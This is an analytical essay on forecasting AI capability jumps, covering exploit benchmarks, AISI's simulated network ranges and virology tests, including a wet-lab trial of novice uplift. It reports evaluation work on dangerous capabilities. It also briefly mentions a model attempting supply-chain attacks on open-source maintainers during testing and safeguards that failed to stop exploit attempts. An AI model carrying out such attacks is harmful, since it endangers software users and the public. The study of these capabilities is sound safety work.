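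The rise also looks less abrupt across companies than within one, because GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, between Opus 4.6 and the two leaders. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks, often because it concluded that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped early. Stopping early can therefore lower a score, but it doesn't seem to explain Opus 4.6's result. When Opus 4.6 was given six hours instead of two, it reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and made almost no progress after that.

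Mythos Preview solved about 21% of the tasks for both V8 and ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, and it does have fewer successes, but it also has fewer tasks. The kernel was harder for Mythos Preview, which solved 6% of kernel tasks. OpenAI's models improved most sharply on the kernel, from one exploit by GPT-5.4 to 22 by GPT-5.5.

With defences on, all of Opus 4.6's exploits failed, while 45 of Mythos Preview's still worked. A tester who counted only exploits that work against a normally protected system would therefore have missed the early signs in Opus 4.6's results.

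### One gain in capability on three tests

The same two models differ much less at finding flaws. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a description of each, without having to write an exploit. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%.

Log-odds make the tests comparable, as they did for FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index. The last column shows how many steps it would take to raise a score from 10% to 90%, where one step is the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

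| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Rise in log-odds | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 67% | 83% | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| ExploitGym | 1.7% | 17.5% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 72.4% | 5.8 | 0.8 |

One step in capability thus covers about a fifth of the rise on CyberGym and more than the whole rise on the Firefox test. If only the 239 ExploitGym tasks that someone has solved are possible, the rise there becomes steeper, taking 1.3 steps, but it is still much less steep than on the Firefox test.

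Much of the difference comes from the number of stages. CyberGym requires roughly the first two tiers of ExploitBench, while an exploit requires all five. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 triggered 59% of the flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 90%. Opus 4.7 got memory access inside the sandbox on 50% of the flaws it triggered, but never got outside. Mythos Preview got memory access inside the sandbox on 95% of the flaws it triggered, got outside on 60% of those, and then ran its own code on 86% of the flaws where it got outside. These shares multiply, so moderate gains at the early stages and a large one at the sandbox raise the rate of full exploits from zero to 44%. The rise on the Firefox test is even steeper because nearly all its trials depend on the same two flaws, so the tasks vary too little in difficulty to smooth the curve.

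Two OpenAI models show a similar pattern. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, the CyberGym score rose from 81.8% to 85.6% and the ExploitGym score from 25.95% to 39.5%, as Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports. In log-odds, ExploitGym rose 2.2 times as much as CyberGym, compared with 2.9 times for the two Claude models. (OpenAI's test conditions must have been more generous than those of Wang and colleagues, in whose runs GPT-5.5 solved 13%.)

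The Firefox result doesn't meet the strict definition of a burst because it rests on so few flaws, and the ExploitGym result doesn't meet it either. ExploitBench comes closest, since one new model exploited almost half of its flaws, but that model failed to exploit the rest.

### What warning there was

The ability to find flaws improved first. The best agent in the CyberGym paper reproduced 22% of the flaws in the benchmark. Opus 4.5 reached 51% in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 67% in February 2026. These scores showed that models were getting better at the early stages of an attack, but not that the later stages were about to follow. The score rose by 16 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by another 16 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, although only Mythos Preview could write exploits.

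The two successes in March were a more direct sign, and Anthropic interpreted them correctly. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them and that this gave defenders the advantage. They added that the gap was "unlikely" to last very long at the current rate of progress and urged developers to use the time to secure their software, but they gave no date. The public had 32 days' warning before Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic may have had little more. Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as the work of the previous month, so testing of the new model probably began at about the time the warning appeared.

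A numerical forecast would hardly have helped, because nobody knew the slope, a, which measures how steeply success rises with each doubling of capability. A success rate of 0.8% is 4.8/a doublings below the 50% threshold. If capability doubles every four months, the threshold is about 5 months away with a slope of 4 and about 27 months away with a slope of 0.7. Mythos Preview, which came about two months after Opus 4.6, passed it.

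Partial credit would have given a stronger signal, as Schaeffer and colleagues' work on scoring would predict. Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control in 38 of the 250 Firefox trials (15.2%), which is much harder to dismiss as luck than two exploits. But Anthropic made the experiment a graded test only after Firefox had fixed the flaws, and the March report gives only the two successes. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which show the intermediate stages best, both appeared in May, after the jump.

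Anthropic also had a test, SCONE-bench, on which models had been getting better at exploitation quickly for a year. It uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and steal the funds in a simulation, and its score is the amount stolen. The total stolen had doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5, and Cheng and colleagues report that it has doubled every 0.7 months since. On 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model.

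These doubling times exaggerate the growth in skill. Even the slower one implies that the total taken grows about 1,900-fold in a year, which is possible only because contracts hold very different sums, so one more success can multiply the total. Mythos Preview's lead came largely from being the only model to exploit all 12. Cheng and colleagues write that the trend has not yet levelled off, but on this set of contracts a better model could now gain only by taking more money from each. The trend was a fair reason to expect rapid progress in exploitation generally, but it could not be used to predict when models would be able to exploit a browser.

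Anthropic's training plans would not have given any warning of these abilities either. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for them, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic restricted access to the model when announcing it.

### Later models

Later releases include models with intermediate scores on the Firefox test. Opus 4.8 exploited the flaws in 8.8% of trials, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives 131 full exploits in 250 trials for Opus 5 (52.4%), 221 for Mythos 5 (88.4%) and 245 for Mythos 5.1 (98.0%). Models with intermediate ability are therefore possible, but Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 after its strongest model, which made the rise look more sudden than if they had come first.

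Progress in finding flaws and progress in exploiting them have also continued to diverge. In April, Carlini and colleagues ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, without pointing them to any flaw, and graded the worst crash they could cause at each one. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest of five grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two and took full control of ten programs. By September, Anthropic was using a smaller set of about 830 entry points with known crashes. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found a flaw in 79% to 80% of cases, but took full control in 4, 13 and 17 cases respectively. A tester who tracked only the finding rate would have concluded that progress had stopped. Anthropic no longer reports CyberGym results because the best models score too close to the maximum.

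Scores on ExploitBench are also nearing the maximum. Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, though Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that this score combines five attempts per flaw. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these old flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on this new set and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The drop from 100% to 39.0% may be partly because Astra remembered some of the old flaws, and partly because the new ones were harder or scored differently. While working on the new set, the model also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit, so for a model at this level, finding flaws and exploiting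 them have begun to merge.

Models still can't solve the hardest tasks on real systems with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The human difficulty labels evidently don't match the order in which models learn to solve tasks, so a model may solve its first "hard" task before it can solve all the easier ones.

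By the summer, open-weight models had not crossed the second cliff, which is using a flaw to run their own code. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. It ran its own code on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. No public model had achieved code execution in the standard set-up that spring either. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

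## Attacks on whole simulated networks

An attacker who can exploit one program must still find the other machines on the victim's network, move from one to the next and recover when something fails. A model's ability to do all these steps in a single attempt can be tested on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks with ordinary hacking tools and no human help. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, even expert-level hacking tasks test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take experts hours, days or weeks.

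Models don't always rank the same on ranges as on short tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly equalled Opus 4.6 on most of AISI's short tasks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2 did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's first range. A model can evidently match another on most of the separate skills and still be worse at combining them.

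### Steps and completed attacks on The Last Ones

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The model begins with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI left a route for it to find and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as grouped into nine milestones.

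Testers can score an attempt by how many steps the model reaches or by whether it completes the attack. Completion is more closely tied to harm, but it is scored only as pass or fail, and attempts are so expensive that testers usually run only ten. Step counts give more information from the same ten attempts.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
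| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. Completions alone are weak evidence that it was better than Opus 4.6. Three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all by Mythos Preview, but if the two models had been equally good, all three successes would still have been Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. The average number of steps completed shows the improvement more clearly, rising from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview.

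AISI also ran older models, going back to GPT-4o, and they got less far. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart on which GPT-4o's progress levels off early in the attack, while the newest models keep progressing as they use more tokens. Step counts therefore rose well before any model completed the attack. This gave a general warning, but whether anyone could have used the counts to predict the date of the first completion is a separate question.

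Suppose the steps come in a fixed order, each has the same chance p of success, and an attempt ends at the first failure. Then

average steps = p + p² + … + p³²

chance of completing the attack = p³²

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a p of 95.3% and a 22% chance of completing the attack. An average of 22 steps corresponds to a p of 97.6% and a 46% chance. By this calculation, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview halved the failure rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, and doubled the chance of completing the attack. A tester who had Opus 4.6's average in February would have concluded that a first completion was close, and it came two months later.

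The first attempt to complete all 32 steps came when the average was only about two-thirds of that. Attempts vary a great deal, so the best ones reach the end long before the average does. The average had risen by six steps in two months, and extending that trend in a straight line would have been misleading, because it would not reach 32 until late July.

The steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been, Opus 4.6 would have had only a 9% chance of failing all ten attempts. Mythos Preview's failures also suggest uneven difficulty. Its ten attempts covered about 220 steps, and the three completed attacks account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged nearly 18 steps. With equally hard steps, failed attempts would have averaged 13 or 14. Models seem to have passed the early steps fairly easily and met the main obstacles later. The seven failed attempts also got barely further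 than Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps, so most of the rise in the overall average came from the three completed attacks. Testers who report only an average would miss this pattern, which is the more worrying one because a model that gets past the main obstacle tends to finish.

### A second range and a newer version of the same model

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, yet it was still unsolved after a model had completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones. The number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

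The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April failed on Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI concluded that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. When a model gets stuck early in a chain of steps, the test doesn't show how well it would do on the later ones. A tester can check those separately by starting the model past the obstacle.

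Anthropic later gave AISI a version of the same model from further along in its development. In May, AISI reported that this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The newer version's six completions of The Last Ones, up from the earlier version's three, are weak evidence of improvement by themselves, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in the same direction about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

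AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new model release. Anyone who counts warning time in releases may miss an improvement to a model that keeps its old name. The two reports here were only about a month apart.

### Zero Energy

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network because they had no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. In April, AISI warned that such ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it then built a series of harder ones.

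The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate systems for the company's general business, administration and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

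The main difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI planted no route for the models to find. Designers who plant a route know that a solution exists and roughly how hard each part is, but without one they can't know that the network can be broken into until somebody does it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the outcome for three OpenAI models.

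| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models can't be ranked by success rate, but the newer one was almost three times as fast. Time and cost can therefore still track progress after a range is saturated.

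AISI was also struck that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

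A range gives warning only if testers start building it while models are still far from completing the previous one. Zero Energy took five months to build. If AISI had started when a model first completed The Last Ones, in April, the range would have been ready around September, when GPT-6 Astra, the first model able to solve it, arrived. If AISI had started in February, when Opus 4.6 was averaging half the steps of The Last Ones, the range would have been ready in July. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed it then, and GPT-6 Astra would have solved it two months later. Running the test takes much less time than building the range. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November.

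### Whether GPT-5.6 Sol gave a sign

Zero Energy was solved the first time it was used, so GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on it could not have served as a warning, however far they got. AISI adds that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. But the model's results on other tests were already available in the summer.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it could also find and exploit previously unknown flaws in several widely used kinds of system. Irregular found clear weaknesses against hardened targets and on tasks that required coherent reasoning over a long time. Zero Energy involves both, so Sol's failure there is unsurprising.

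GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores on Irregular's tests of single skills should have counted as a stronger sign that success on the whole Zero Energy attack was near. In Irregular's September comparison, success at simulated network attacks rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, and success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Gains like these make a large difference in a long attack. A ten-step attack would work about 54% of the time if each step succeeded 94% of the time, and about 20% of the time if each step succeeded 85% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy.

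### What a jump from none to all can show

Zero Energy is a single task, so its change from no successes to only successes within two months isn't enough to establish a burst. Any single task goes from failed to solved at some point, and long chains do so especially abruptly. Measuring the spread of difficulty requires the thresholds of at least two tasks.

The jump in capability may also have been smaller than it looks. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, like the other models. Twelve failures rule out only success rates above 22%, at 95% confidence, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes rule out only rates below 76%. The log-odds of success at those two limits differ by 2.4, which is about the same as the rise on ExploitGym from Opus 4.6 (1.7%) to Mythos Preview (17.5%). So an improvement that looks moderate on a benchmark of 898 flaws could have been enough to change the result on a single range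 from no successes to all successes.

More attempts on Zero Energy would narrow these limits, but only for one network. The dates on which models first solved several ranges are better evidence of spread. The success rate on The Last Ones passed 50% around April or May, judging by Mythos Preview, which solved it in 3 and later 6 of 10 attempts. The rate on Zero Energy passed 50% between July (GPT-5.6 Sol) and September (GPT-6 Astra). The two thresholds are therefore two to five months apart, or about half a doubling to one doubling at AISI's earlier rate of one every 4.7 months. If progress was twice as fast by then, the gap is about one to two doublings.

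This gap is small given that AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones, though it can't quantify the difference. Security measures that would slow a human intruder considerably may delay models less than AISI assumed. Or models may have improved very fast over the summer, in which case the tests' capability thresholds are further apart than the dates suggest.

Three ranges are too few to settle this, especially as AISI designed each one to fit the models it expected. More ranges between the two extremes would help. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) covers three newer ranges with stronger defences than the first two. The two models performed about equally well on them, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, so its failure fits the order in which the OpenAI models failed and succeeded. If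 AISI ran Opus 4.6, both versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on all its ranges under the same conditions, it could put the ranges on a common scale and measure the gaps between them directly.

### How much of a real attack the range covers

The NCSC, which advises British organisations on computer security, published its own assessment on the same day. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic security standards, but believes such attacks would probably be detectable. According to the same report, the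 NCSC also warns organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and asks them to install security updates within hours instead of days.

At the same time, the NCSC cautions against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The conditions of the test give good reasons for that:

- AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
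- No security team was watching the network, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. Only automated protection on individual machines was running.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems left over from earlier years. This gives an attacker less to search through but also fewer ways in.
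- The goal was narrow. The models didn't have to stay hidden, keep their access or do any damage.

The set-up also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as intruders with a foothold. The 100% success rate therefore covers only the part of the attack after entry, and the rate for the whole attack could be lower. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

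The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these limits, because avoiding detection is the skill that improved least. Irregular measured it at 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra, while the other skills it tested reached 100%. If an attack on a closely watched network requires every skill, evasion now determines when such an attack becomes possible. Zero Energy didn't test evasion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully.

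In other ways, the range seems to understate the danger. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds, larger token budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker, who could do the parts that are hard for the models. Many organisations also have much weaker defences than Zero Energy.

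"Step change" fairly describes what models can now do. In April, the best model completed an attack on a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and by November two models were reliably breaking into a much better defended one that had no planted route. AISI says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. The evidence for a sudden jump in the underlying progress is weaker, because between those dates AISI had no comparable range in use where models might have shown intermediate results.

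Real attacks have so far changed less than results on the ranges might suggest. A week before AISI published its results, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used freely available hacking software and either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses.

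## Virology: a written test and a laboratory trial

A hacking model can carry out an attack by itself, but when a model gives advice on biology, a person still has to do the physical work. The danger therefore depends on the user as well as the model. To measure it, researchers have given models written questions about laboratory problems and compared beginners working in a laboratory with and without AI. Models from the first half of 2025 did better than most experts on the written questions but gave beginners in the laboratory little measurable help.

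### A line crossed before the test came out

In April 2025, Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 43.8%. According to METR, it outperformed 94% of the virologists.

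The experts' average looks low partly because the test uses the kind of all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking out all the true ones and no others. If a question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one independently, 78% accuracy per statement gives a score of 22%, and 87% accuracy gives about 44%. On those assumptions, o3 made a little over half as many mistakes as the average virologist, which is a clear lead but a smaller one than its doubled score suggests.

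A benchmark gives advance warning only if people can see scores approaching a threshold before models cross it. Here, the first published scores were already past the threshold. Until then, developers could cite models' worse-than-expert scores on biology benchmarks as evidence that the risk was low. METR's essay, by one of the organisers of the laboratory trial, explains that this argument fails once models outperform experts. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

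Testers can run older models on the same questions to find out when the best models passed the average virologist, though only to within the gap between two releases. The two published scores already allow a rough estimate. The rise from 22.1% to 43.8% is 1.0 in log-odds. If the test's slope lies between those of WeirdML (0.08 per index point) and OTIS Mock AIME (0.25), that rise equals 4 to 13 points on Epoch AI's index, or three to ten months of progress at 15 points a year. The crossing would then have happened between about June 2024 and January 2025. By April 2025, it was too late for this date to help anyone prepare. Older models' scores are more useful for measuring the test's slope, which would help predict when models will pass a higher line on it.

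### What experts had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if models gained certain abilities. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

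The median forecast was that models would reach the abilities in the survey in 2030, but they reached some within months. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that o3 already matched the top team on the virology test. Models could probably also give strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats, another ability in the survey.

The fivefold rise in risk, to 1.5%, is hard to interpret because the median expert gave a slightly lower figure, 1.25%, for a world where AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That is a much more dangerous ability than answering questions well. The experts may have assumed that a model with such a high score would also be very useful in practice, or they may have considered each scenario without comparing it to the others. The institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, after o3 had met the condition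 on the virology test, and the median estimate for a similar disaster was again 0.3%. So 1.5% is a poor estimate of the risk from a model that merely passes the test.

The experts also thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

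### Beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in four-hour sessions on tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

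The team randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but they had to work out for themselves how to do each laboratory task and which materials to request. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

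Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including a preliminary exercise and a final measurement task. No difference was statistically significant in the full group. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but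 the data are also compatible with no benefit.

The main result is only weak evidence against such a benefit because so few people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed it. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

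Completing the workflow also requires success at every task, and AI helped most clearly with the easiest one, growing cells. Raising success at that task from 55% to 69% would multiply the chance of completing the whole workflow by about 1.25 if the other tasks stayed as hard as before. Five people finished without AI, so this would mean about one more.

The trial's first measurable sign of practical uplift was in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

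### Forecasters wrong in both directions

Before the results were known, 77 people predicted them for the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median predictions for completing the three core tasks:

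| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people in that group should have finished. Only four did, which rules out true rates above about 13% with 95% confidence. The virologists' estimates were the furthest off, though there were only 17 virologists. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner.

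The two surveys erred in opposite directions. The first panel expected models to take about five more years to match the best virologists on a written test, but o3 was about to do so. The second panel expected mid-2025 models to more than double the number of beginners who finished, and they did not. The panels were made up of different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that specialists had underestimated how much harder it is for a model to enable a beginner to do an experiment than to answer questions about it.

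Of the 65 forecasters who took part again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak after learning the results, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial to find a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%.

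### Bad advice and untrained hands

The most common explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained from experience and hard to put into words. On this view, written advice can't replace practice, so even a much better model would help beginners only a little. Some of the participants' experience supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

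*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on DNA assembly. Before any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method for joining them. A model could in principle solve that part on its own, since it requires only analysis of the sequences.

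Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, because the right pieces were among those they had requested. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if most of the others had failed during the lab work. But the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another 4 had used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Their success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

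The models caused at least some of these wrong plans. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that they often produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong materials. On the same kind of question, 2026 models recommend the right pieces and method, which the earlier models got wrong. They also no longer make several of the other serious mistakes, and they handle badly written prompts better. Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted by Turner (2026) in *November 2026 links*, conclude that the 2025 models did not provide the help that a current model could have.

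The trial's results allow a rough estimate of the effect of better advice. Suppose all 60 people had started with a correct plan and 41% of them had assembled the DNA. That would be about 25 people, instead of 12. Four of the actual 12 also completed the other two core tasks. If the same third of the 25 had done so, about eight people would have finished, or 11% of the group. That is double the actual rate and equal to what forecasters expected for 2030, but far below the 27% they had predicted for 2025. It probably overstates the effect of better advice alone, since the people who found a correct plan may also have been more careful workers. A repeat of the trial at the same size would probably not detect an effect this small.

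Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so bench skill was also an obstacle. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that this obstacle is smaller than people think, because “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The paper also argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

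The trial supports part of this argument. The organisers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it within eight weeks. Jia and colleagues also point to the thousands of students who learn laboratory skills every year, but this is weaker evidence because students have teachers and working equipment. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and connecting all the steps, which a person acting alone would have to do, but a determined person could spend much longer than eight weeks. A lack of bench skill is therefore better seen as a delay than a permanent barrier, and better AI advice could shorten that delay.

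### Large gains on paper, and help for experts

The contrast between written and practical work also appears when people use a model to answer written questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This comparison favours the novices because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

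The novices used many of the same models as the participants in Active Site's laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The lowest plausible gain on the written test (2.63) is about as large as the highest plausible gain in the laboratory (2.62). Accuracy on questions and success at physical tasks are different measures, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

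Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. The novices therefore did not make full use of the models' ability even before any lab work, because they asked the wrong things or rejected good answers. In Active Site's trial, too, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. An uplift trial measures both a model's ability and its users' skill with it, so results may rise as users get more practice even if the models stay the same.

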